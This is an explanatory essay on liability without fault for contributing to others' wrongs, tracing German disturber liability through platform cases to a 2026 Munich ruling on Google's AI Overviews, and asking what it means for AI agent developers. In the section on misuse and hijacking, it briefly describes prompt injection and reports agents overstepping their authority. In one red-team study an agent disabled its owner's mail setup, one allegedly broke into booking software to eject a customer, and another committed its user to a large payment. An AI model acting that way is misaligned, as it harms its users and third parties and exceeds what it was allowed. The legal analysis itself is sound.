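# Liability without fault for contributing to others' wrongs, and what it would require of AI agent developers

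## What it means to be liable for someone else's wrong

Liability for another person's wrong is the exception in most legal systems. People are ordinarily liable only for their own conduct, and only if they meant the harm or failed to take reasonable care. A burglar must compensate his victim, but the shop that sold him the crowbar and the landlord who rents him his flat owe nothing. Most countries also have rules that allow courts to act against some of those connected to a wrongdoer, including accomplices, employers, owners of premises and, more recently, companies that run websites. These rules differ mainly in how much such a person must have known or done, and in what the court can order.

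The old rules now have a new use in cases involving AI agents. An AI agent carries out tasks by acting through software, accounts or websites, while a plain chatbot only answers questions. The company that trained an agent's model rarely intends the harm the agent does or knows about it in advance, so the company is usually not liable under a rule that requires intent or knowledge, but might be under a rule that requires neither.

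The number of people who can set an agent to work has grown fast. Codex, an agent OpenAI first built for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). By late September, OpenAI was reporting over 35 million for Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work together, according to IT之家's Chinese news report on the company's developer day, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The two counts cover different products, so they don't yield a growth rate. For Codex alone, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over a tenth of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week.

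### From intent to strict liability

Here, the primary wrongdoer is the person who commits a violation, and a contributor is someone else whose conduct helped cause it. The trigger is what makes a contributor liable, and possible triggers range from very demanding to requiring almost nothing.

Intent is the most demanding fault requirement. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that under English criminal law an accessory must intentionally encourage or assist a crime. The help can be tiny, so liability can depend almost entirely on the accessory's state of mind. In *R v Gianetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal accepted that a man who hears of a plan to kill his wife and replies "oh goody" has given enough encouragement.

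Knowledge is a lower bar than intent, since people can knowingly help with something they don't want. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), an American court considered a woman who kept the books for her partner, a burglar. He killed a householder during one of his burglaries. She had not planned the killing or known of it, but the court still held her liable for the death. In 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court built on that case in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, in which relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The companies won. The Court held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted in Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) adds that courts must weigh knowledge and the amount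 of help together, so that less of one requires more of the other, and that mere inaction counts for little. A developer that knows only that some of its millions of users will misuse its agents looks a lot like Twitter in that case.

Negligence drops the need for knowledge. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend may sincerely expect him to get home, but a reasonable person would have kept the keys. American courts have a formula for this, the Learned Hand test, which Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, applies to AI. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

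B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. Take a van hire firm that could check each driver's licence for £2. If one unchecked hire in a thousand ends in a £20,000 accident that the check would have prevented, the expected harm is £20 per hire and skipping the check is negligent. At £50 per check it would not be. Herbosch thinks the test strains when the product is an AI agent, because a victim often cannot tell whether the harm came from careless development or from the errors that even a well-made system will produce.

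Intent, knowledge and negligence are all forms of fault. A duty to check falls just outside them. Suppose somebody tells the owner of a market hall that one of the stalls sells counterfeit handbags. The owner sells nothing and may have had no reason to suspect anything before. But if he does not now investigate and stop the sales, a court can order him to. The fullest version of this rule is German disturber liability (*Störerhaftung*), under which the contributor's duty to check (*Prüfungspflicht*) covers whatever measures are reasonable for someone in that position. This is close to negligence, since both hold the contributor to a standard of reasonable conduct. The practical difference is in the remedy. The brand owner does not have to prove that the hall's owner is to blame for the sales, but in exchange gets only a court order and no money.

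Under strict liability, reasonable conduct is no defence. A delivery firm that hires carefully and trains its drivers well still pays for the harm when one of them runs a red light while making deliveries. This is vicarious liability, which requires a wrong by the driver. Other strict liability rules require no human wrongdoer. The keeper of a dangerous animal pays for the harm it does, and Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that the victim sues the keeper because nobody can sue an animal.

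Much of the argument about AI companies is over this last step, from negligence to strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects American courts not to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, when there are still few norms for what counts as careful.

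### Orders, damages and funds

The market hall's owner and the delivery firm are both liable "without fault", but the consequences are quite different. The owner faces an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something, while the delivery firm faces damages.

Suppose an agent posts a false accusation of fraud about a shopkeeper. If the law offers only an injunction, she can have the post removed and make the company behind the agent prevent a repeat, but she bears the loss of the customers who left in the meantime. If the law offers only damages, she recovers that loss, but the court doesn't tell the company what to change. The company may build a filter, restrict what the agent can post, or change nothing and pay damages if it decides that is cheaper.

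That difference partly explains why courts grant injunctions on weaker triggers, since an order to stop something usually costs less than paying for the harm already done. It also means that the two remedies affect safety differently. An injunction can require a particular safeguard, though usually only after a first violation has happened or is close. Damages give a company a reason to act before any violation, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the company would actually have to pay, so it is weaker for a company that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay in full.

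"No-fault" has another meaning that has little to do with either. Since 1974, a public fund in New Zealand has paid people injured in accidents, whoever caused them, and in exchange the injured have mostly lost the right to sue for compensation. No-fault car insurance in some American states works similarly, with each driver's own insurer paying first. Under such a scheme, nobody has to be liable to the victim. That may suit victims well, but the fund does not by itself make companies take precautions.

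In a January 2026 draft, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, asked whether a person can be liable for AI harm without being at fault, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The final text, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, followed in July and covers only harm that nobody intended. The solicitor Whittaker, who sat on the expert group behind it, summarises the result in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. An employer can be vicariously liable when an employee does wrong while using AI. Strict product liability currently applies only to AI inside physical goods such as robots and probably excludes pure software, which leaves contract and negligence for most agents.

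### The people around an agent

Five parties recur in disputes about agents.

- The developer trains a model and offers it, or an agent built on it, to others.
- The deployer is a business that builds the model into its own service or puts the agent to work.
- The user gives the agent its task.
- The outsider has no authority over the agent but can get words in front of it, for instance by sending it an email or writing a web page that it will read.
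- The victim is the person whose right the agent's action violates.

Real chains are often longer. Whittaker notes that the British statement also distinguishes the suppliers of training data and of hosting, and a business may build its agent on an open model that it downloaded and altered. One person can also fill several roles. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts two people who may become victims, a driver who chooses to ride in an autonomous car and a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved in her treatment and has no say in its use.

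The developer is unusual in this list because an AI agent, as Krook observes, takes instructions from both its user and its developer, whereas an estate agent hired by a landlord takes them from the landlord. The developer has already shaped what the system will do through training and through the system prompt, a standing text that applies whatever the user types. It therefore keeps more influence over each task than the maker of a crowbar does, even if it never learns that the task took place.

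### Misuse, hijacking and innocent requests

Krook identifies three possible origins of an agent's crime: the user intended it, an outsider interfered with the agent, or the agent itself departed from what its user asked.

In the familiar case of misuse, a user tells an agent to break into a former partner's email account, and it does. The user is the primary wrongdoer and the agent is the instrument. The developer and deployer are contributors, and the only question is which trigger applies to them. According to Whittaker, they are unlikely to be liable under English law for what bad actors do with an AI system unless the system was obviously dangerous.

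In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of an agent whose user has done nothing wrong. The usual technique is prompt injection: the outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A hijacking can also take less skill. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat access and the power to run commands on their own machines. In one case, somebody other than the owner asked an agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting an email, and it disabled its owner's whole mail setup. The paper lists those who might be at fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the programmers whose framework allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the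 model. It leaves the question open. The agents ran with very few restrictions, so the episode shows that this can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. A hijacking does at least involve a human wrongdoer, even if nobody can find him.

When a user makes an innocent request and an AI agent causes harm in carrying it out, there may be no human wrongdoer for the developer to be liable for. Axios reports that a man in Australia wanted a place in a full fitness class and left the matter to his agent, which allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses an agent whose user wanted meetings and a chance to speak at Davos. The agent found contacts, negotiated with them and agreed to a five-figure sponsorship payment.

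Mukherjee and Chang work through a harder example. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends. To produce it, the agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The copyright owner now looks for someone to sue, under American law as it stood in early March 2026:

1. The agents did the copying, but they are not legal persons and cannot be defendants.
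2. The user is not a direct infringer, because direct infringement requires a volitional act of copying and the user only asked for a report.
3. Contributory liability fails because such a general request is no evidence that the user knew of the infringement or shut his eyes to it.
4. Vicarious liability fails because the user had no practical ability to supervise what the agents were doing.
5. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with plenty of lawful uses.

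Secondary liability, the American term for liability for a wrong that someone else committed, is derivative, so the claimant must first prove that somebody committed a wrong and then connect the contributor to it. When a user makes an innocent request to an AI agent, the user has done no wrong, and the agent cannot commit one in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty. The contributor's liability then has no wrong to derive from. The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, gives this as the reason no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system in English law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the duty has to move to someone who can bear it.

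Krook thinks this leaves a large gap, at least in criminal law, because neither user nor developer can predict what an agent will do. By contrast, Whittaker reports that, according to the English statement, developers and deployers are likely to be liable in negligence for what an AI system does autonomously unless the harm was unforeseeable, although the maker of a general-purpose model will mostly escape liability for uses it could not foresee. Herbosch also sees no need for a wholesale overhaul of the law, because agents resemble ordinary products and their makers can be held liable for careless design. Both approaches treat the company's own conduct as the wrong, so neither requires another wrongdoer.

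Much then depends on how specifically a company must have foreseen the harm. Nobody at a developer could have predicted that an agent would throw a stranger out of a fitness class, but many people there could have predicted that an agent built to finish tasks would sometimes go around an obstacle it should have respected. If courts require only that general foresight, negligence covers most cases that begin with an innocent request, and the remaining question is which precautions were reasonable. *Acting with AI* suggests spending caps, narrower authority, and a confirmation step before the agent commits its user to anything costly. If courts require foresight of the specific harm, victims will need a rule closer to the one for dangerous animals.

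Developers also run agents themselves to write code, do research and test new models. A company that does this is developer, deployer and user in one. If its agent breaks into another firm's computers, the company may be the direct actor, in which case the victim does not need secondary liability. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, has raised that possibility for OpenAI. The victim must still prove whatever state of mind the particular wrong requires, and the company can still argue that it lacked that state of mind because the agent acted on its own. That argument is weaker when the company chose the task, set the agent's permissions and could have watched it work.

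## German disturber liability before AI

The rule that lets a court act against the owner of a market hall began as a rule about land. Suppose a man keeps parking on his neighbour's lawn. The neighbour may want money for the ruined grass, or he may only want the car gone, and German law treats these as two claims with different conditions. *Grundlagen des zivilrechtlichen Unterlassungsanspruchs in Deutschland und Europa* (2026) explains the difference with a similar example. To get money under section 823 of the Civil Code, the neighbour has to show that the driver damaged his property unlawfully and with fault. To end the parking, he relies on section 1004, under which an owner can require the "disturber" (*Störer*) to remove an interference and can get an injunction if he has reason to expect more. Section 1004 does not require fault, so a driver who honestly believes that the grass is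 his own still has to move the car.

A claim under section 1004 does not require fault because the disturber only gives up something he never had a right to. Courts therefore have to separate it from a claim for damages under section 823, which does require fault. Gsell (2014) notes that under section 1004 the disturber need only end the interference that still continues. If he has tipped soil onto his neighbour's field, he must remove it whether or not he was careless, but the neighbour must claim for the lost harvest under section 823.

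The text of section 1004 covers only property, but, as with property, everybody must respect a person's name, reputation or copyright, even without a contract with the holder. German lawyers call such rights absolute. *Durch Beseitigungs- und Unterlassungsansprüche (Abwehransprüche) geschützte Rechte und Güter*, by the law professor Bezzenberger, lists the rights now protected. Some absolute rights, such as copyright and patents, have injunction rules in their own statutes. For the others, courts apply section 1004 by analogy.

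Courts also expanded who counts as a disturber. The German report in LIDC's *Question B*, written for a 2025 congress of competition lawyers, traces this to well before the internet, citing a 1983 judgment on copy shops by the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH), Germany's highest civil court. The BGH later adapted its existing doctrine to online auctions and file hosts.

### What the claimant has to show

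An injunction against a contributor requires an objectively unlawful violation, a willing and adequately causal contribution to it, and a breach of the duty to check. TU Darmstadt's *CyLaw-Report X* (2007), a set of teaching slides, applies these elements to an auction site where someone sells fake watches.

A violation is objectively unlawful if the act breaks the law regardless of what the person who did it knew. A seller who believes his fake watch is genuine still infringes the trade mark. This partly resolves the difficulty with innocent requests to AI agents. The claimant does not have to find anybody who was at fault, but some act must still count as the violation, and even that requirement is unsettled. Dohnke (2013), in *Vorfeldschutz im Immaterialgüterrecht*, found that German courts had not consistently decided whether a contributor's liability derives from someone else's actual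 violation or is a separate liability for creating a danger.

A contribution is "willing" if the contributor wanted to do what he himself did, whether or not he wanted the violation. Somebody who switches on a Wi-Fi router therefore contributes willingly to whatever others do over it. The contribution is adequately causal if it made the violation more likely in a way that is not wholly outside ordinary experience, a test that excludes little besides freak chains of events.

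These two elements alone would cover the router's owner, its manufacturer and arguably the electricity company, so the third mostly determines who is liable. Dohnke quotes a formula from a 2009 patent judgment of the BGH, under which a contributor can be liable without intent, but causing the violation is not enough. The claimant must usually show that the contributor breached a legal duty that serves to protect the violated right.

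How much checking is reasonable (*zumutbar*) depends on what the contributor does. A domain registry handles applications automatically and cannot judge who has the better claim to a name. In *ambiente.de* (2001), the BGH held that a registry must cancel a domain name only if someone points out an unambiguous violation or a court has found one, according to *WILMAP Germany*, Stanford CIS's collection of rulings on internet services. The duty also does not always extend to a contributor whose service plainly helped the wrongdoer. In BGH (2010), the owner of historic buildings and gardens sued a platform over the unauthorised commercial use of pictures of them. The owner lost because a platform is liable only for violations it can recognise.

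The LIDC report describes the disturber as someone who "culpably" contributes by breaching a duty of care. In practice, though, a court considering an injunction decides which measures an operator of this kind can reasonably take from now on. It does not have to establish whether anyone on the staff was to blame for missing the first violation.

### What the contributor then faces

Most disputes begin with a lawyer's warning letter, which demands that the recipient stop the conduct and sign an undertaking not to repeat it. If the demand is justified, the recipient also has to pay the lawyer's fee, so disturber liability can cost money even without a trial. Brainguide's *Haftung des Anschlussinhabers für sein WLAN* explains that, at the time of the 2010 Wi-Fi case below, the Copyright Act capped this reimbursement for private individuals at 100 euros for a first warning about a minor infringement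 in a simple case. The right holder still owed his own lawyer the full fee.

The copyright lawyer Jan Bernd Nordemann explains in Wolters Kluwer's *Germany* (2023) that the BGH for years used the criminal law's categories of perpetrator and accomplice to decide who owed damages. An accomplice must intend to help with the wrong. A platform that merely failed to check was neither perpetrator nor accomplice, so it owed no damages and could be liable only as a disturber. But according to Dohnke, the BGH's patent judges conceded in 2009 that it was an open question how far contributors should owe damages.

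The limited remedy also kept the doctrine from conflicting with the European safe harbour for companies that store other people's content. According to a press release translated by the trade mark owners' association MARQUES, the German version of that rule protects these companies from damages and criminal liability but not from injunctions.

If the contributor ignores an injunction, the claimant can ask the court for a fine. The usual wording, as in the application in OLG Dresden (2025), a dating agency case, provides for a fine of up to 250,000 euros or detention of up to six months for each breach. If the contributor is a company, its managing directors would serve the detention. Total detention cannot exceed two years. These penalties apply only to breaches of court orders. In a decision reported by the lawyer Damm (2014), the Hamburg appeal court refused to apply them to an undertaking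 signed out of court, even though the signatory had copied the statutory wording into it.

The fine goes to the state, not to the victim, and unlike the injunction, it requires fault. In LG München I (2023), a patent case, the court imposed its fine for a "culpable" breach. A company that took every reasonable measure and still missed one infringing offer should therefore not have to pay, however absolute the injunction sounds. Fines can also fall far below the ceiling. LG München I's *Ordnungsgeld wegen Zuwiderhandlung gegen Unterlassungsurteil* (2025) reports a fine of 1,500 euros against a defendant who left an article with a forbidden statement online. A large company would hardly notice that amount, and might not notice 250,000 euros either. Its total exposure depends on how many separate breaches a court counts.

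### Rolex and the duty to prevent repeats

The leading case on online platforms is *Internet-Versteigerung I* ("Internet Auction I") of March 2004. Sellers on the auction site Ricardo offered watches that they openly described as fake Rolexes. According to the TU Darmstadt slides, prices ran from 60 to 399 marks, so no buyer could have thought the watches were genuine. Rolex sued the site for an injunction, information and damages.

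The BGH rejected the damages claim because the auction site was neither a direct infringer nor an accomplice. As BGH (2012) later restated the reasoning on direct infringement, the host of an auction does not offer the counterfeit goods, put them on the market or use the trade mark in its advertising. The site was not an accomplice because users posted their offers through an automatic process and the company did not know about them.

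The court's ruling on the injunction was a compromise that has shaped the law since. The site did not have to examine every offer before publication, because that would have made the business impossible. But once somebody notified it of a clear infringement, it had to remove the offer and take precautions against further infringements of the same kind (a stay-down duty). The judges also took into account that the site earned a commission on every sale, including sales of fakes.

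Rolex won its first judgment in October 2000 but did not get its final injunction until April 2008, although the site could have built the disputed precaution in a few months. A seller violates a trade mark only when acting in the course of trade, and someone selling off personal belongings may not be. The BGH's 2008 judgment recounts that it sent the case back in 2004 for the lower court to determine whether these sellers had acted in the course of trade. According to the same judgment, the final order forbade the site to give others the opportunity to sell watches under the Rolex marks that did not come from Rolex.

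*Internet-Versteigerung II* (2007) defined the precaution more specifically. The BGH thought it reasonable for an auction site to run software that flags suspicious offers, such as a luxury brand name at a very low price, and to have employees review the results. It also allowed an injunction before any violation if the claimant had concrete grounds to fear one. The BGH's headnotes also tie the doctrine to European law, which requires member states to let owners of intellectual property act against intermediaries but leaves the details to each state, and in Germany disturber liability supplied most of those details.

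### A router and its factory password

In the auction cases the duty began with a notice, but *Sommer unseres Lebens* (2010) shows that it can begin without one. Someone had shared the pop song of that name over a private individual's Wi-Fi connection, and the owner could prove he was on holiday at the time, according to the Wi-Fi provider Hotsplots (2010). The record company wanted damages, an injunction and the cost of its warning letter. The Frankfurt trial court largely agreed with the company, but the appeal court did not. The BGH then decided in favour of an injunction, according to *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* (Schweda, 2010). The owner owed no damages, because he had neither shared the song nor meant to help anyone share it.

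The owner had encrypted his connection, but his mistake was to keep the manufacturer's password. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court regarded setting a sufficiently secure password of one's own as a minimum standard for home users in September 2006. The court judged him by the standard at the time he installed the router, so he did not have to keep buying newer security.

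A private router owner has a duty from the first day, while an auction company's duty begins only after a notice, mostly because the precautions differ in their burden and consequences. Changing a password takes a few minutes, costs nothing and also protects the owner's own data. Checking every auction in advance would have ended the auction business. The court also made clear that the safe harbour concerns that had protected hosts did not protect a private router owner. Parliament later narrowed this liability for open Wi-Fi. According to the German tourism association DTV (2024), a right holder can now ask for little more than the blocking of particular sites and cannot charge the operator for a warning letter.

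### RapidShare and the business model

Files stored on a server are harder to check than auctions, since neither a name nor a price reveals what is in them. RapidShare, a Swiss company, let anyone upload a file and get a link to it. The service had no search function, but other websites collected the links. In *Alone in the Dark* (2012), the games company Atari complained that users were sharing its game of that name through it.

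The BGH accepted that RapidShare could not inspect every upload, but held that deleting the reported file was not enough, because other users could have uploaded the same game. RapidShare also had to look for further copies. The court mentioned a word filter for the game's title, followed by a manual check, and a search through a small number of link collections. It held that a filter does not become unreasonable because it misses some violations, as can happen when users rename their files. This reasoning matters for almost any automated safeguard.

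A year later came *File-Hosting-Dienst* (2013), in which the German music rights society GEMA sued RapidShare over more than 4,800 pieces of music. Stanford CIS summarises what the court found about the company's business:

- RapidShare charged for premium accounts that made mass downloading easier, where an ordinary cloud storage service would charge for space.
- Users could stay anonymous.
- By the company's own account, 5 to 6 percent of use was abusive, which came to around 30,000 infringing acts a day.

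The judges thought that RapidShare encouraged infringement, although they did not think it had designed its service mainly for that purpose. They therefore imposed a stricter duty than the year before. The company now had to search the web actively for links to the reported works on its servers, using search engines, social networks and its own crawlers where necessary. The duty applied to each work for which a right holder had reported a specific infringement, even if, as with GEMA's list, there were thousands of them.

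Because some 94 percent of use was apparently lawful, the court did not order RapidShare to shut down or check everything. But in the court's reasoning, 5 to 6 percent of such heavy use was still a great deal of misuse. A company with tens of millions of users cannot rely on a low rate of misuse as a complete defence if its own pricing or design makes the misuse more attractive.

### Autocomplete

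In the cases so far, users supplied all the illegal content, but *Autocomplete* (2013) concerned words that Google's own software had put together. When people typed a businessman's name, the search box suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". He and his company sued, arguing that he had no connection with either.

The BGH rejected Google's argument that the suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. It treated them as Google's own content because the software created something new out of users' behaviour, so the host's safe harbour did not apply. The court still reasoned much as it had about the auction site. It held that making Google check every suggestion in advance would be unreasonable, so the company was responsible only once it knew that a particular suggestion violated somebody's rights. From then on, Google had to stop showing the suggestion and guard against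 similar violations of the same person's rights. The court sent the case back for a new decision on that basis.

Because the content was Google's own, the possible remedies included damages as well as an injunction. *Autocomplete* is therefore a borderline case of disturber liability, in which Google faced liability as a direct actor but had a contributor's duty to check. It is also the closest of the older cases to AI-written text, and a Munich court has since ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries in its search results.

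### How some hosts came to owe damages

By 2013 the BGH had developed demanding duties, but the sanction for breaching them was mild. A host that ignored a notice for months risked an order to do what it should already have done, plus the cost of a warning letter. European law changed this for copyright through the question of what counts as infringement.

Under the EU's copyright directive of 2001, only the right holder may communicate a work to the public. The BGH asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a platform does this itself when its users upload illegal copies. One case concerned music on YouTube. Another concerned medical textbooks on the file host uploaded, run by a company called Cyando, where users stored the books and posted the links on other sites. The European judges answered both in *YouTube and Cyando* in June 2021. As a rule, a platform does not communicate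 its users' uploads merely by providing the service. It does if it plays an indispensable role in making them available and, in addition, breaches one of three duties, which Nordemann's 2023 commentary describes as follows:

1. It must promptly delete or block specific infringing content that it knows about.
2. If it knows, or ought to know, that users in general infringe copyright on the platform, it must take suitable technical measures to counter this credibly and effectively.
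3. It must not knowingly promote infringement, for instance through a business model that encourages it.

The BGH applied this in *YouTube II*, *uploaded II* and *uploaded III* in June 2022. A host that breaches one of the duties is now itself an infringer and can owe damages. By then, more than six years had passed since the first judgment in *uploaded II*, according to the procedural record in BGH (2018).

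The first duty under the new rule keeps much of the old rule. A notice must describe a clear infringement precisely enough for the host to recognise it without detailed legal analysis. The host must then block the file and prevent identical uploads and similar infringements of the same work, including by other users. The host has acted too late if the content is still there two days after the notice.

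The second duty goes well beyond *Internet-Versteigerung I* because it applies before anyone reports anything. According to Nordemann, most platforms that store large amounts of user content will have the general knowledge that triggers the duty, and report buttons and takedown forms will not satisfy it. The BGH left open whether a filter like YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploads with reference copies, is enough. Nordemann thinks a filter that recognises only identical files is not enough.

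On the third duty, the facts were much worse for uploaded than for RapidShare. The court found that 90 to 96 percent of the files available on uploaded were infringing, and that the company's prices and its payments to users encouraged such uploads.

Under the older doctrine, a host could face a court order without being at fault. Under the new one, it owes damages for a deliberate or negligent breach of duty, so the change is not a move to strict liability. A host that takes the required measures does not owe damages for infringements that get past them. But a host that waits for a court order before complying may now owe compensation for the delay.

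Since 2021, a separate statute has also made large content-sharing sites liable for users' uploads unless they make best efforts to get licences and keep reported works off the site. The judge-made rule therefore matters most for services the statute doesn't cover.

In October 2024, the BGH applied disturber liability to an online marketplace in *Manhattan Bridge*. A seller on Rakuten had advertised a television with somebody else's photograph of the bridge. Nordemann (2025) reports in *German news on the EU liability concept for indirect infringers of copyright* that the court extended the rule for video and file hosts to marketplaces, but narrowed the duty because the television itself infringed nothing. After a clear notice, the marketplace had to look for listings that used the photograph in a similar way, as far as this was technically and economically reasonable, but not for every use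 of the photograph on its site.

The same judgment reached a different result for the photographer's right over copying, which is separate from the right of communication to the public. The seller had made a copy on Rakuten's server by uploading the picture. For copying, the BGH kept to the criminal law categories, under which Rakuten was neither perpetrator nor accomplice. Even an injunction based on disturber liability failed, because the copying was over by the time Rakuten learned of it.

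### What remains of the older doctrine

Disturber liability still covers contributors to copyright infringement whose role is not indispensable, but it is not yet clear who they are. Nordemann argues that operators of content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users, can owe damages, and he cites a 2023 decision of the Cologne appeal court. Access providers, which only connect people to the internet, are more likely to face only a blocking order, and rightholders must first try to pursue those more directly responsible. In a 2015 case brought by GEMA against Deutsche Telekom, the BGH refused to order the blocking of a site full of links to pirated music because GEMA had not tried hard enough to find the people behind it. A false address in the domain register did not excuse GEMA from searching further, and it should have considered hiring an investigator or going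 to the police.

The position is less certain for trade marks, where the online cases began. Nordemann argued in 2023 that the new liability should apply to them too, but neither the European court nor the BGH had decided this. Until one of them does, a marketplace that fails to act on counterfeit watches may face only an injunction, even though it could owe damages for a copyright-infringing photograph of the same watch.

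Violations of personality rights, such as false statements that damage someone's reputation, also remain outside the copyright rules. The duty to check has developed differently for these violations, because a platform often cannot tell from a complaint whether a statement is false. In the *Jameda* case of 2016, an anonymous user of a site for rating doctors gave the equivalent of a D minus to a dentist, who doubted that the user had ever been his patient. The BGH ruled that the site had to do more than ask the reviewer whether he stood by his rating. It had to request evidence of the treatment, such as prescriptions or other records, and pass on to the dentist whatever it could without unlawfully identifying the reviewer. The site's promise of anonymity increased its duty, because it left the dentist with nobody else to turn to.

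## German rulings on AI-generated statements and outputs

A person had typed in the dentist's bad grade in *Jameda*. But in LG München I (2026), which Munich's regional court decided on 28 May 2026, the accusation came from one of Google's AI Overviews, and no human had written it. AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results.

The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary GeraMond. In January 2026, when someone typed in the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). According to the overview that then appeared, the shop was a scam, was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid and often changed its name to make itself harder to identify. Google's system had mixed the publishers up with other companies. The first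 source cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days later the overview was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the text had changed and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious companies. Google argued that this removed any risk of repetition. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old text again. Any developer whose system generates new wording for each answer has the same difficulty, because one acceptable answer proves little about later ones.

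The injunction, which is not confined to Germany, forbids eight statements about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, with the usual threat of a fine for each breach. Google had to show that most of the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, reasoning that an opinion generated by an algorithm is nobody's conviction and mainly serves Google's business. Damages were not at issue because the publishers had applied only for a preliminary injunction.

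### Why the court treated Google as a direct disturber

Section 1004 covers direct disturbers, whose own conduct causes the interference, and indirect disturbers, who contribute to interference by someone else. Auction sites and file hosts are indirect disturbers, and search engines usually are too. In 2018 the BGH held that Google had to act on a search result only after receiving specific notice of a violation that was obvious at first glance. It reasoned that people cannot sensibly use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it finds.

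Google wanted its AI overviews to be treated like search results. The Munich court refused, above all because the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The software had also answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and added advice on what to do. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and was the only one with influence over its algorithms. The court also saw no reason to extend the BGH's leniency towards search results to overviews, since Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anybody, and people could search the internet before overviews existed.

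*Autocomplete* was a closer precedent, since the BGH had not required Google to act there until it was notified, even though the suggestions were Google's own content. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond a suggested search term, which only helps users ask a question, while an overview answers it. They also rejected the argument that readers can check the links. German courts already hold that a newspaper headline can be unlawful on its own if it makes a complete statement, since some people read only the front page.

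The court also argued that a claim against the linked pages' authors would have failed because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious one would therefore have no remedy against anyone.

In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker notes that search engines have always ranked and arranged material automatically, and doubts that putting the result into sentences should by itself make it the company's own statement. This is a fair objection to part of the court's reasoning, but it has less force against the invented connection with other companies, which was not in the source material. An overview that accurately summarises somebody else's false accusation would be a harder case.

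### No notice to wait for

A claim against an indirect disturber depends on the duty to check, which for most online services begins when they receive a notice. A direct disturber has caused the violation himself, so the claimant needs to show only the violation and a risk that it will happen again. In principle, a claimant could therefore get an injunction against a provider in Google's position after a single false statement, even if nobody had complained to the provider before.

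The Munich court suggested that Google might have to check the content of an AI overview only after a notice, but left the point open because the publishers had notified Google twice. It decided that, after a notice, Google must compare the overview with its sources and cannot limit itself to obvious violations. Law firms have read this differently. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* interprets the judgment as rejecting notice and takedown altogether. Grünecker describes a duty that starts with a notice, and expects this part of the judgment to matter more to search engines than the question of whose content the overview is. TCI Law's reading fits direct liability better, but a higher court could adopt Grünecker's and still uphold the injunction.

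For a provider that has not received a notice, TCI Law prefers a prominent warning at the top of the overview. Google currently puts a small grey one at the end, which TCI Law doubts is enough. TCI Law also considers programming the AI never to say anything negative about a person or company, but dismisses this as useless because people often consult an AI when they suspect a problem, such as a phishing email. The judgment suggests a more useful safeguard, comparing each claim with the linked pages before showing it. This would probably have caught the invented connection, which a warning would have left on the page.

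Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary*, written before the Munich ruling, argues against treating the provider as a direct disturber, because it does not actively produce the infringing text and often cannot foresee it. Feng would instead hold the provider liable only if it negligently failed to take reasonable precautions within its power. The provider would normally learn of infringements from notices by right holders or trusted third parties, though riskier applications might need monitoring in advance. Companies that only supply a model to other businesses, or release it openly, would not have to look for specific infringements or filter outputs. This proposal is easier on developers, but the first victim of each error would have to find and report it.

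The two most relevant European laws did not help Google either. The court held that the AI Act did not apply because the parts already in force only let people complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to their existing remedies. The safe harbour for hosts, now in the Digital Services Act, still lets national courts order a host to end a violation. In any case, the court did not regard Google as a mere host of the overview. Feng reaches the same conclusion from the Digital Services Act's definition of hosting, which covers information that a user has provided and asked the service to store, not text that a model generates.

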